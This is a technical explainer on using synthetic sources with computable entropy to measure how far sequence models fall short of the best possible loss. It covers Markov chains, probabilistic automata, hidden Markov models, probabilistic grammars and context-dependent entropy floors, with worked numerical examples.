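# Measuring Sequence Models Against a Known Source: Entropy, Cross-Entropy and the Limits of Synthetic Tests

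## Entropy, cross-entropy and the distance between a model and its source

A sequence model assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next, given the symbols so far. The symbols may be letters, words, fragments of words or plain zeros and ones. The large language models behind chatbots are sequence models, and so is a simple table of letter-pair frequencies. Multiplying the next-symbol probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence:

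Q(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = Q(x₁) × Q(x₂ | x₁) × … × Q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

For texts that end, Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, add a last factor, the probability of a special end-of-string symbol. One of their examples is a coin whose first toss is fair. If it lands heads, every later toss is also heads. If it lands tails, each later step is equally likely to be another tails or the end. Half of the probability is then on a sequence that never stops, so the next-symbol probabilities do not add up to a distribution over finite strings. One can still model endless sequences, but must measure their unpredictability per symbol because the total usually grows without limit.

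The usual score for a sequence model is its loss on text it did not train on. The model gives each symbol a probability just before that symbol appears, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. The loss is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural; one bit is about 0.693 nats. According to The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling*, the common machine-learning libraries compute the loss in nats although the textbook definitions use bits, so it is worth checking the units before comparing two published figures.

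### Why a loss on real text is not a distance

A lower loss is better, but the best possible loss on English is above zero because even a perfect model could not be certain of a writer's next word. Researchers have been estimating this minimum since the middle of the last century, but nobody knows its exact value. The Gradient gives the example of a model with a loss of 7: without knowing the minimum, we cannot judge how far the model is from it or how much effort a further improvement deserves.

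A model's loss on real text gives an upper bound on the text's entropy. In a typical case, *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) trained a language model on sentence structures written out as strings and used its loss as an upper estimate of how unpredictable those structures are. The true figure could be just below the loss or far below it.

Two models can be compared on the same text even though the lowest possible loss is unknown, because it is the same for both and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. Comparisons between different texts or languages are easier to get wrong. A model may score worse on one language simply because that language is less predictable, and Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, warn that ignoring this when reading a loss can lead to false conclusions. In one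 experiment they held the unpredictability fixed by taking roughly 200,000 sentences of newspaper English and reordering the words of each sentence in reversible ways that kept its length. Such reordering does not change the unpredictability, so any rise in the loss had to come from the models. The loss did rise, and it rose most under the shuffles that did most damage to local word patterns. This method gives only differences, so the absolute distance between the model and English stays unknown.

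To get the absolute distance, the experimenter has to define the source, the random process that generates the training and test sequences. The idea dates back to the start of information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon treated both English and a made-up five-letter language as processes that pick symbols with certain probabilities, and he recommended artificial languages for "constructing simple problems and examples". The experimenter knows the probabilities of a made-up source, and can therefore calculate the best possible loss.

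### Definitions, and the identity that connects them

Write P for the source's probabilities and Q for the model's. The surprisal of an outcome x is −log P(x), which is small for likely outcomes and large for rare ones. Entropy is the average surprisal:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. Entropy is also the average number of binary digits that the best possible code needs per outcome.

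The entropy rate of a source is the average unpredictability of its next symbol given the whole past. Shannon proved that two quantities converge to it as N grows: the entropy of a block of N symbols divided by N, and the entropy of a single symbol given the N − 1 before it. Neither quantity ever increases with N, and the second is always at least as close to the entropy rate as the first. If the source has a finite number of internal states and the symbols seen so far reveal the current one, the entropy rate is the average of the next-symbol entropy in each state, weighted by the share of time the source spends in that state.

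Cross-entropy mixes the two distributions. The source picks the outcomes and the model supplies the scores:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log Q(x)

This is the loss the model would have on an unlimited supply of fresh data from the source. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The connection takes one line. For any outcome, −log Q(x) equals −log P(x) plus log [P(x) / Q(x)]. Averaging each term over the source's outcomes gives

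H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

The cross-entropy is therefore the sum of the source's entropy, H(P), and the model's divergence from the source. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes the divergence as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode the source's output with a code designed for the model. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that H(P) does not depend on the model's parameters, so the same parameters minimise both the cross-entropy and the divergence. Ordinary training therefore already reduces the divergence, but it does not report its value.

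Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, use the same identity per word, dividing each term by the length of the sequence. Because they study real text, they can only assume that the divergence is below some small number ε, which they describe as unknown. With a synthetic source, we can measure ε, which we call the gap from here on.

The gap can never be negative. The proof needs only the fact that ln u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Working in nats, and summing over the outcomes that the source can actually produce,

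−KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)] ≤ Σ P(x) [Q(x) / P(x) − 1] = Σ Q(x) − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the model's probabilities for those outcomes add up to at most 1. Equality holds throughout only if Q(x) = P(x) for every outcome. This result is Gibbs' inequality, and it means that no model can have a true cross-entropy below the entropy of the source. If a measured loss is below that entropy, either the test sample happened to be easier to predict than average, someone computed the wrong entropy, or the model had access to information that the calculation left out.

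KL divergence, the gap between a model and its source, is a "distance" only in a loose sense. Tse (2017), in *Lecture 3*, notes that it is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality, so it is not a metric. If the source is a 0.9/0.1 coin and the model is a 0.8/0.2 coin, the divergence is 0.0529 bits, but if the coins are swapped, it is 0.0641 bits. The divergence is infinite if the model gives probability zero to any outcome that the source can produce.

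The divergence over a whole sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at each next symbol, where the expectation is over pasts that the source generates. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) sets out this chain rule for both general sequences and Markov chains. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) applies it to an automaton, a source with a finite set of states, by grouping all the pasts that lead to the same state. The source has the same next-symbol distribution after every past in a group, but a trained model's distribution may vary, so the sum within each state still has to run over the separate pasts.

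Perplexity is the loss on another scale, calculated as the exponential of the loss in nats or 2 to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely symbols. A model's perplexity divided by the perplexity of the floor is the exponential of the gap in nats.

### A two-symbol example

One example of a source is a Markov chain that emits zeros and ones, where each symbol depends only on the one before it. After a 0, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. After a 1, both symbols are equally likely.

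In the long run the chain has to switch from 0 to 1 as often as it switches back. If π₀ and π₁ are the long-run shares of zeros and ones, then 0.1 π₀ = 0.5 π₁, so zeros are five times as common as ones and the stationary shares are 5/6 and 1/6. The next symbol has an entropy of 0.4690 bits after a 0 and 1 bit after a 1. Weighting by the shares gives the entropy rate:

5/6 × 0.4690 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.5575 bits per symbol

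Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, study this family of chains with general switching probabilities. They prove that a single-layer transformer (the neural network design behind current language models) can in principle reach the floor, a loss equal to the entropy rate.

Suppose a model has the right probabilities after a 1, but after a 0 it gives another 0 a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Its expected score after a 0 is −0.9 log₂ 0.8 − 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.5219 bits. Its cross-entropy is 5/6 × 0.5219 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.6016 bits, which is 0.0441 bits above the source's entropy rate. The chain rule gives the same gap directly, since the divergence is 0.0529 bits after a 0 and zero after a 1, and 5/6 × 0.0529 = 0.0441.

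A cruder model ignores the preceding symbol and always predicts 0 with probability 5/6. Its cross-entropy is the entropy of the symbol frequencies, 0.6500 bits, so the gap is 0.0925 bits. Only one symbol in six is a 1, but about three quarters of the gap arises after a 1, because the model's prediction is furthest from the source's probabilities there.

| Predictor | Cross-entropy (bits) | Gap (bits) | Perplexity |
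|---|---|---|---|
| The source's own probabilities | 0.5575 | 0 | 1.472 |
| 0.8 in place of 0.9 after a 0 | 0.6016 | 0.0441 | 1.517 |
| Symbol frequencies only | 0.6500 | 0.0925 | 1.569 |
| Equal chances every time | 1.0000 | 0.4425 | 2.000 |

*Local to Global* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified one-layer transformer on these chains and shows that training can settle at exactly the loss of the frequency-only model, depending on the starting values of the parameters. A model that settles there has learned nothing about the order of the symbols, but someone who saw only its loss of 0.65 bits, against 1 bit for guessing, might well conclude that it had.

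These figures are averages over everything the source can produce, so a short sample can reverse the ranking. For example, given the first 0 in the sequence 0 0 1 0, the source assigns the remaining symbols a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045, while the model with the 0.8 error assigns them 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08, so the wrong model has the lower loss. Such reversals become rare in longer samples, since Shannon also proved that almost every long sequence from a source like this has a surprisal per symbol close to the entropy rate.

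### The procedure

An experiment with a known source has five steps. A second experiment by Someya and colleagues shows all of them.

1. Choose a source. They generated 225 random probabilistic automata with alphabets of 32 to 64 symbols and 16 to 32 states.
2. Compute its entropy from the source's own probabilities, without sampling. Their automata produce strings that end, so the entropy per symbol is the entropy of a whole string divided by the average string length plus one, the extra one being the end-of-string symbol.
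3. Sample the data. Each automaton supplied 20,000 strings for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.
4. Train the model on the strings with the ordinary next-symbol loss. They trained a four-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward.
5. Measure the gap. They subtracted the exact entropy from the model's loss on the test strings.

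The transformer's gap was consistently larger than the LSTM's, and for a given alphabet size, automata with more states produced larger gaps. Because step 2 removes each automaton's own unpredictability, the gaps can be compared across the 225 languages, while raw losses could not.

The choice in step 1 largely determines what a gap can mean. If the model cannot represent the source, some of the gap will remain however long the training lasts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by using a synthetic language that a small GPT-style transformer can represent. The language is much less predictable than the two-symbol chain. It has 1,024 symbols, each symbol in a sequence depends on the previous 16, and a typical context leaves the equivalent of 177 equally likely continuations. But its probabilities come from a formula simple enough for the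 transformer to reproduce exactly, so any gap that remains after training must come from the limited data or the training itself.

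## Sources whose probabilities can be computed

To test a model against a known source, the experimenter needs the source's entropy and the probability of the next symbol after any past. For the simplest families of sources, both take a few lines of arithmetic. For richer families, the next-symbol probabilities can still be computed exactly, but the experimenter often has to bound the entropy or estimate it from samples.

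### Markov chains and random walks

In a Markov chain of order k, the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols. Its probability is an entry in a table with one row for each possible context. For a first-order chain that moves from symbol i to symbol j with probability Pᵢⱼ and has long-run shares πᵢ (which satisfy πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢ Pᵢⱼ), the entropy-rate calculation from the two-symbol example becomes

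h = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

The same formula covers higher-order chains if whole contexts replace single symbols. The designer chooses every entry in the table and so has full control of the entropy, but the table grows quickly with the order. With 10 symbols, the table for a chain of order 5 has 100,000 rows.

A random walk on a graph is a chain with far fewer numbers to choose. At each step the walker moves to one of the current node's neighbours, all equally likely, and the sequence lists the nodes in the order of the visits. If the graph is connected and every link runs both ways, a node's long-run share is dᵢ/2E, where dᵢ is its number of links and E is the total number of links. With these shares the walker crosses every link equally often in each direction, so the shares stay as they are. The formula reduces to

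h = Σᵢ (dᵢ/2E) log dᵢ

In a square of four nodes with one diagonal, two nodes have three links and two have two. A random walk on this graph has an entropy rate of 0.6 × log₂ 3 + 0.4 × log₂ 2 = 1.351 bits. Without the diagonal, the rate is exactly 1 bit. The designer changes the entropy rate by adding and removing links.

### Deterministic probabilistic automata

An automaton's next symbol depends on its current state, which can carry information from arbitrarily far back. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the emitted symbol together fix the next state, but the symbols are still random. (Information theorists call this property unifilarity.) Anyone who knows the automaton and its current state can therefore track the state from symbol to symbol and, again, predict by looking up a row in a table. The entropy rate is the state-weighted average described in the previous section.

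A standard example is the Even Process. *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2019) uses it to introduce the family. The process has two states, A and B. In state A, it either emits a 0 and stays in A or emits a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In state B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. The 1s come in pairs, so every run of 1s between two 0s has even length.

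The process enters B only from A, and does so half the time, so it spends half as much time in B as in A. The shares are 2/3 and 1/3. The next symbol has an entropy of 1 bit in A and 0 in B, which gives

h = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 bit per symbol

The best predictor counts the 1s since the last 0. If the count is odd, the state is B and the next symbol is certainly a 1; if it is even, both symbols are equally likely. A fixed window of recent symbols is not always enough, because a window containing only 1s does not show whether the count is odd or even. As *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* points out, no Markov chain of finite order can generate this process. The process never produces 010, 01110, 0111110 and so on, an endless list in which no string contains another. A source with only two states can therefore test unlimited memory. Marzen and Crutchfield's trained networks fell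 short of the optimum on this one.

For automata whose strings end, the calculation also needs the expected number of visits to each state before the string ends. Let λ be the row of starting probabilities and M the matrix of probabilities for moving from one state to another, summed over symbols. The sum I + M + M² + … equals (I − M)⁻¹, and λ(I − M)⁻¹ lists the expected visits. To get the entropy of a whole string, we multiply each state's expected visits by the entropy of the choice made there, with stopping as one of the options, and add the results. Someya and colleagues use the same inverse to calculate the probability that a string begins with given symbols, and from it the next-symbol probabilities.

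Their random generator lets the designer set the number of states, the number of symbols and the mean string length μ in advance. It gives each state at least two main outgoing symbols, draws their weights from an exponential distribution and adds a small constant so that every symbol is possible in every state. The string ends at each state with probability 1/(μ + 1), which makes the mean length exactly μ. The layout of the transitions and their weights come from separate random draws, so the experimenter can keep one and vary the other.

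Experimenters can also list all automata of a given small size and work through the whole list, which avoids picking a convenient example. Marzen and Crutchfield count 1,338 distinct layouts with four states and two symbols, though there are more than a million with six states.

### Hidden Markov models

If a symbol no longer determines the next state, the automaton becomes a general hidden Markov model (HMM). Even an observer who knows every probability in the model may be unable to tell which state the model is in.

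One of the smallest examples, the simple nondeterministic source, has two states, A and B. In A, it always emits a 0, then stays in A or moves to B. In B, it either emits a 0 and stays or emits a 1 and returns to A. The two options in each state are equally likely. An observer who sees a 1 knows that the source is now in A, but can't be sure of the state after a 0.

The forward algorithm turns this uncertainty into exact predictions. It keeps a belief, a row η with the probability of each state given the symbols so far. For each symbol x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j. With **1** for a column of ones, the prediction and the update are

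P(x | past) = η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The first line adds up the probabilities of all the ways x could come next. The second keeps only the possibilities consistent with the observed x and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The work per symbol grows with the square of the number of states and does not depend on how many symbols came before.

In the example, the belief in B is 0 after a 1. It rises to 1/2 after one 0, 2/3 after two, 3/4 after three, and n/(n + 1) after n. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is always half the belief in B. Two hidden states therefore produce infinitely many beliefs, each with a slightly different prediction.

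*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) traces these beliefs in the internal activations of transformers trained on HMM output, and notes that two different beliefs can imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses the probabilities computed from the belief as the target for language models that read HMM output in their prompt.

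The entropy rate is harder to compute. Averaging the next-symbol entropy over the hidden states, as for a deterministic automaton, gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits in the example. This is too low because it assumes that the observer knows the state. Averaging the entropy of the transitions gives 1 bit, since each state has two equally likely transitions. This is too high because the transition taken from A does not immediately affect the output. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, warn against the second mistake in particular.

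The correct average is over beliefs, each weighted by how often it occurs. David Blackwell derived this formula in the 1950s, but it rarely yields a number directly because the beliefs usually form an infinite set with no simple description. The example is an exception because the belief depends only on the number n of 0s since the last 1, and each n has a long-run share of (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺². Adding up the terms gives about 0.678 bits, which matches the value in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*. According to *Exponential Bounds for Convergence of Entropy Rate Approximations in Hidden Markov Models* (Travers, 2012), no closed formula is known for HMMs in general, and most researchers believe none exists.

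What one can always compute is a pair of bounds. By Shannon's result, the entropy of the t-th symbol given the t − 1 before it is an upper bound. If the observer also knows the hidden state in which the sequence started, the entropy of the same symbol is a lower bound. As t grows, the upper bound falls, the lower bound rises, and knowledge of the starting state matters less and less. For the example, they are:

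| Position t | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.8113 |
| 2 | 0.6556 | 0.6887 |
| 3 | 0.6722 | 0.6800 |
| 4 | 0.6761 | 0.6784 |

Four symbols are enough to determine the entropy rate to within 0.0023 bits. Travers proves that the upper bound approaches the entropy rate exponentially fast whenever any two states can emit the same string and end up in the same state. This condition is easy to check, and a randomly chosen layout satisfies it with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of states grows. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data* (2026) gives a related rate of α^⌊M/N⌋ for the error from using only the last M symbols of a hidden process of order N, where α depends on how quickly the influence of earlier states fades.

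Exact bounds require a sum over all strings of length t, which becomes impractical for large alphabets or slowly converging sources. The alternative is to generate one long sequence, run the forward algorithm along it and average the entropy of the prediction at each step. *Asymptotics of Entropy Rate in Special Families of Hidden Markov Chains* (2008) lists several groups that independently developed Monte Carlo methods for this. Successive predictions resemble one another, so the error shrinks more slowly than it would for independent samples. Jurgens and Crutchfield estimate that 1 per cent accuracy takes roughly 10,000 times as many steps as the resemblance lasts.

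The designer controls the states, symbols and transition probabilities, but a complicated hidden structure can still produce simple output. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state HMM for which the possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal, the Cantor set, although every belief implies the same next-symbol probabilities. Its output is equivalent to a series of tosses of a biased coin. A model that has learned only the frequency of heads predicts it as well as any model can, so a zero gap on this source would not show whether the model can track hidden states.

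### Probabilistic context-free grammars

A source with a finite number of states cannot keep count of brackets nested to arbitrary depth, but a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) can. It begins with a start symbol S and keeps replacing placeholders, called nonterminals, according to rules with fixed probabilities until only words are left. Suppose S becomes "a S b" with probability 1/2 and "a b" with probability 1/2. The grammar then generates ab with probability 1/2, aabb with probability 1/4, aaabbb with probability 1/8, and so on.

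The rules give the probability of a complete sentence as a sum over all the trees that produce it, each tree contributing the product of its rule probabilities. Next-word prediction needs the prefix probability, which is the total probability of all sentences that begin with the words so far:

P(next word w | prefix) = P(prefix followed by w) / P(prefix)

In the small grammar, sentences beginning with aaa have a total probability of 1/4 and those beginning with aaab have 1/8, so the word after aaa is b with probability 1/2. The word after aaab is always b, because aaabbb is the only sentence that begins this way.

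Most grammars allow infinitely many continuations, so nobody can add them up one at a time. Stolcke (1993), in *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities*, solved the problem by adding probabilities to Earley's parser, which reads a sentence from left to right while keeping a list of all partly finished rules that fit the words so far. The parser repeats three operations:

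- Prediction adds every rule that could start at the current position.
- Scanning matches the next word and moves each fitting rule one place forward.
- Completion returns from a finished phrase to the rule that was waiting for it.

Stolcke attaches two probabilities to each item on the list. The forward probability sums over all derivations that produce the words so far and pass through the item. The inner probability covers only the item's own stretch of words. The forward probabilities of the items that have just scanned a word add up to the prefix probability, so one pass through a sentence gives the probability of every word in it.

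Rules that begin with their own nonterminal complicate prediction. If S can become "S b" with probability q, the parser keeps predicting the same rule, each time with another factor of q, and would get the probabilities wrong if it stopped after the first round. The full series 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1 − q). For several nonterminals whose expansions can begin with one another, the corresponding sum is a matrix inverse, (I − P_L)⁻¹, where P_L contains the probability that one nonterminal's expansion begins with another. The parser needs to compute this inverse only once per grammar.

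Prefix probabilities can still take a lot of computation. The work grows with the size of the grammar and, in the worst case, with the cube of the sentence length. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) applied a version of Stolcke's method to a grammar with 2.5 million rules, learned from a corpus of books. The method was so slow at this scale that they computed exact left-to-right probabilities for a sample of only 1,100 tokens. They mention faster algorithms that appeared while they were working.

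The entropy of the trees is found by solving a set of linear equations, one for each nonterminal. A nonterminal's entropy is the entropy of its rule choice plus the expected total entropy of the nonterminals that rule produces. For the small grammar, the equation is H = 1 + ½H, so H is 2 bits. The average sentence has four words and an end marker, so this is 0.4 bits per symbol.

Here every sentence has exactly one tree, so the entropy of the trees is also the entropy of the sentences. If a sentence can have several trees, the equations give only an upper bound on the sentence entropy. The transition entropy of an HMM is too high for the same reason, because some of the random choices can't be recovered from the output. In such cases, one can estimate the sentence entropy by sampling sentences, computing each one's total probability with a parser and averaging the negative logarithms.

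A designer must also make sure that the sentences end. With the rules "S becomes S S" and "S becomes a", half of all derivations never finish if the first rule has probability 2/3. If its probability is below 1/2, a derivation ends with probability 1 and the mean sentence length is finite.

Within these limits, a single parameter can control how random the output of a whole family of grammars is. Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, study grammars with random rule weights and a temperature-like parameter that determines how unequal the weights are. At high values, all rules are about equally likely and the text is nearly random, with an entropy near the maximum. Lower values concentrate the probability on a few rules. In the limit of many nonterminals, there is a sharp transition at a parameter value below which the entropy rate no longer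 grows with the number of nonterminals. An experimenter can thus generate many grammars of similar difficulty without writing any rules by hand.

### A neural network as the source

A neural sequence model can serve as a source for training another model. The experimenter freezes the first network and samples sequences from it. Its output layer gives a probability for every possible next symbol, and if each symbol is drawn with exactly these probabilities, they are the true probabilities of the source. The network doesn't have to be a good model of anything else, so it can be randomly initialised or a trained language model such as OpenAI's GPT-2.

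No formula gives the entropy of such a source, but entropy is an average surprisal, so one can estimate it by drawing n sequences, summing −log P along each and taking the mean of the sums. The standard error is the standard deviation of these sums divided by √n, so halving it takes four times as many sequences. The estimate usually improves if, as in the HMM method above, one sums the entropy of the whole next-symbol distribution at each step instead of the surprisal of the symbol drawn.

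If the source is small enough, sampling is unnecessary. In *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021) used a randomly initialised LSTM with seven tokens, including the end marker, and at most ten tokens per sequence. This allows about 12 million sequences, few enough to compute the probability of every one. They also mixed the network's distribution with random weights that ignore the content of a sequence. To do this, they raised the two to the powers α and 1 − α, multiplied them and rescaled the result. The source has only the network's structure at α = 1 and no structure at α = 0. Rescaling requires a sum over all possible sequences, which is one reason for keeping the source so small.

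Temperature offers a cheaper control. It raises each next-symbol probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so it works one step at a time and leaves the new probabilities exact. The effect is easy to follow in the two-symbol chain of the previous section, where a 0 follows a 0 with probability 0.9 and both symbols are equally likely after a 1:

| Temperature | Probability of 0 after 0 | Share of 0s | Entropy rate (bits) |
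|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.558 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.874 |
| No upper limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

For any one context, raising the temperature T never lowers the entropy of the next symbol. In nats, the entropy changes with T at a rate of Var(ln P)/T³, where P is the symbol's original probability and the variance is over symbols drawn at temperature T. This rate is never negative, because a variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all the possible symbols are equally likely.

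Raising the temperature can nevertheless lower the entropy rate of the whole source, because it also changes how often each context occurs. Consider a source that picks one of two symbols with probability 0.495 each, or a third with probability 0.01 that starts a fixed run of 99 further symbols. At temperature 1, these runs make up about half the output, and the entropy rate is 0.54 bits per symbol. At temperature 2, the third symbol is picked more than six times as often, the runs make up 87 per cent of the output, and the entropy rate falls to 0.17 bits per symbol. Experimenters should therefore measure the entropy rate again after every change of temperature.

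### What makes a source a good test

The entropy must be known more accurately when the gap between the model's cross-entropy and the source's entropy is small, because any error in the entropy causes an equal error in the measured gap. An estimate accurate to 0.01 bits is good enough if the gap is half a bit, but useless if it is 0.005 bits. Strong models on easy sources leave small gaps, so Markov chains and deterministic automata are better choices for testing them, since their entropy has no sampling error.

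A good source also lets the experimenter vary the difficulty without changing the entropy. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* compares three binary processes that all have an entropy rate of 2/3 bit: the golden mean process, the Even Process, and a process that repeats a three-symbol pattern. The golden mean process is a Markov chain in which a 1 follows every 0 and both symbols are equally likely after a 1, so optimal prediction requires only the preceding symbol. In the three-symbol pattern, two coin tosses are followed by a symbol that is 1 exactly when the tosses differ, and the observer has to work out from the output where each group of three begins. According to the fitted curves, statistics over blocks of about 11 symbols bring the apparent entropy within 0.01 bits of the true rate for the Even Process, while the third process needs blocks of about 20. A model with a small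 gap on the first process and a large one on the third has a problem with memory or computation, since both processes are equally random.

Finally, the source should have far more likely sequences than the training set can hold. A sequence of 15 symbols from the Even Process has an entropy of about 11 bits, equivalent to about 2,000 equally likely sequences. A training set of 20,000 such sequences would contain most of those that appear in a test, so a model could score well by memorizing them. At 300 symbols the entropy is about 201 bits, and sequences almost never repeat.

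Long sequences alone are not enough, however, because a model can still memorise what follows each context. The two-symbol chain can produce endlessly many different sequences, but a table with two rows gives all its next-symbol probabilities exactly. The 1,024-symbol language at the end of the previous section, in which each symbol depends on the last 16, has 2¹⁶⁰ possible contexts. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so a model can come close to the language's entropy on new text only by learning something of the rule that generates the probabilities.

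## Which entropy is the right floor

A source's entropy rate is the lowest possible average loss for a predictor given the whole past and the source's exact probabilities. Many models have different information. Some get only the last few symbols, some also get the symbols that follow, and some must estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Each case has a different floor. A floor that is too low makes a perfect model look flawed, and one that is too high can hide real flaws.

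### Limited context

The Even Process, in which 1s come in pairs, has an entropy rate of 2/3 bit per symbol. It emits a 0 only in state A, with probability 1/2, and it is in A two thirds of the time, so one third of its symbols are 0s. A predictor with no context can use only this frequency, so its floor is the entropy of a binary distribution with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, or 0.918 bits per symbol.

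With one symbol of context, the entropy of the next symbol depends on whether the last one was 0 or 1. After a 0, the process is in A and the next symbol has an entropy of 1 bit. After a 1, the process is equally likely to be in B, if that 1 was the first of a pair, or in A, if it was the second. The next symbol is then 0 with probability 1/4, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. Weighting the two cases by their frequencies gives an average entropy of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.811 = 0.874 bits.

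With two symbols of context, there are three cases:

| Last two symbols | Share of the time | Probability of state A | Probability that 0 follows | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 or 10 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.918 |

The weighted average is 0.792 bits. Only a window full of 1s leaves the state uncertain, and longer windows are less likely to be all 1s. In general, the distance from the entropy rate halves with every two extra symbols. It is 0.252 bits with no context, 0.126 with two symbols, 0.063 with four and 0.008 with ten.

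A loss of 0.792 bits is the lowest possible for a model that reads only two symbols, and its gap of 0.126 bits above the entropy rate comes entirely from the short window. An LSTM can carry information over any distance, so if it has the same loss, it has failed to learn that the 1s come in pairs. Comparing it with the two-symbol floor would make it look perfect. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes the same mistake in entropy estimates, where an observer who ignores a source's memory takes the missed structure for randomness.

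The size of this effect depends on the source. The golden mean process and the repeating three-symbol pattern of the previous section both have an entropy rate of 2/3 bit. With two symbols of context, the floor for the golden mean process equals that rate, 0.667 bits. For the three-symbol pattern it is 0.918 bits, because the last two symbols determine the next one only a third of the time, and two symbols are not enough to identify when.

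Even a model with unlimited memory has little context at the start of a sequence. If test sequences start at a random point in the Even Process, the floor is 0.918 bits for the first symbol, 0.874 for the second, and so on. The amounts above the entropy rate of 2/3 bits add up to at most 0.918 bits per sequence. This total is called the excess entropy, and *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives a slightly lower numerical estimate of 0.902. The average floor is 0.713 bits per symbol for sequences of 20 symbols and 0.668 for sequences of 1,000. An experimenter who tests on short sequences and subtracts the entropy rate will therefore find a gap even for a perfect model.

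In *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) split the loss at any context length into the best possible loss at that length and the KL divergence of the model from the best predictor for that length. They tested the split on a synthetic task with 60 random bits and a question token that asks whether two particular bits differ. A predictor that cannot see both bits can only guess, with an expected loss of one bit, so the floor in bits equals the share of questions that need a bit outside the window. They trained a three-layer transformer on samples in which some of the bits were hidden, and its loss came close to the calculated floor across context lengths.

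The two terms can move in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text. Each amount of data had a best context length, beyond which validation loss rose, and this length grew with the amount of data. The floor for web text is unknown, but it cannot rise when the predictor sees more context, so the increase in loss must have come from the models.

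### Predicting the next symbol or filling in a blank

Masked language models such as BERT fill in a blank using the symbols on both sides, so their floor is the entropy of a symbol given all the others. In *Erasure entropies and Gibbs measures*, van Enter and Verbitskiy (2010) call this the erasure entropy, a term they take from Verdú and Weissman. It is never higher than the entropy rate, because knowing the later symbols as well as the earlier ones cannot raise the average uncertainty.

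For the Even Process, the masked floor is zero. In the sequence 0 _ 1 1 0, a 1 in the blank would make a run of three 1s, which the process never produces, so the missing symbol must be 0. The same check determines any single blank if the predictor can see as far as the nearest 0 on each side.

In the two-symbol chain from the first section, only the two neighbours of the blank matter. Given the symbol before the blank, the missing symbol and the one after it have a joint entropy of 2 × 0.5575 = 1.115 bits, while the one after it has an entropy of 0.634 bits on its own. The difference, 0.481 bits, is the uncertainty that remains about the missing symbol once both neighbours are known.

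| Source | Floor with no context (bits) | Left-to-right floor (bits) | Masked floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Two-symbol chain | 0.650 | 0.558 | 0.481 |
| Golden mean process | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.459 |
| Even Process | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0 |

James, Ellison and Crutchfield (2011), in *Anatomy of a Bit*, explain the difference between the last two columns by dividing the entropy rate into two parts. One part is randomness that affects later symbols. The other is randomness that does not affect them, and it equals the masked floor. A fair coin has only the second kind and the Even Process only the first. The paper also gives an exact method for calculating the masked floor from the two states an observer reaches by reading up to the blank, one forwards and one backwards.

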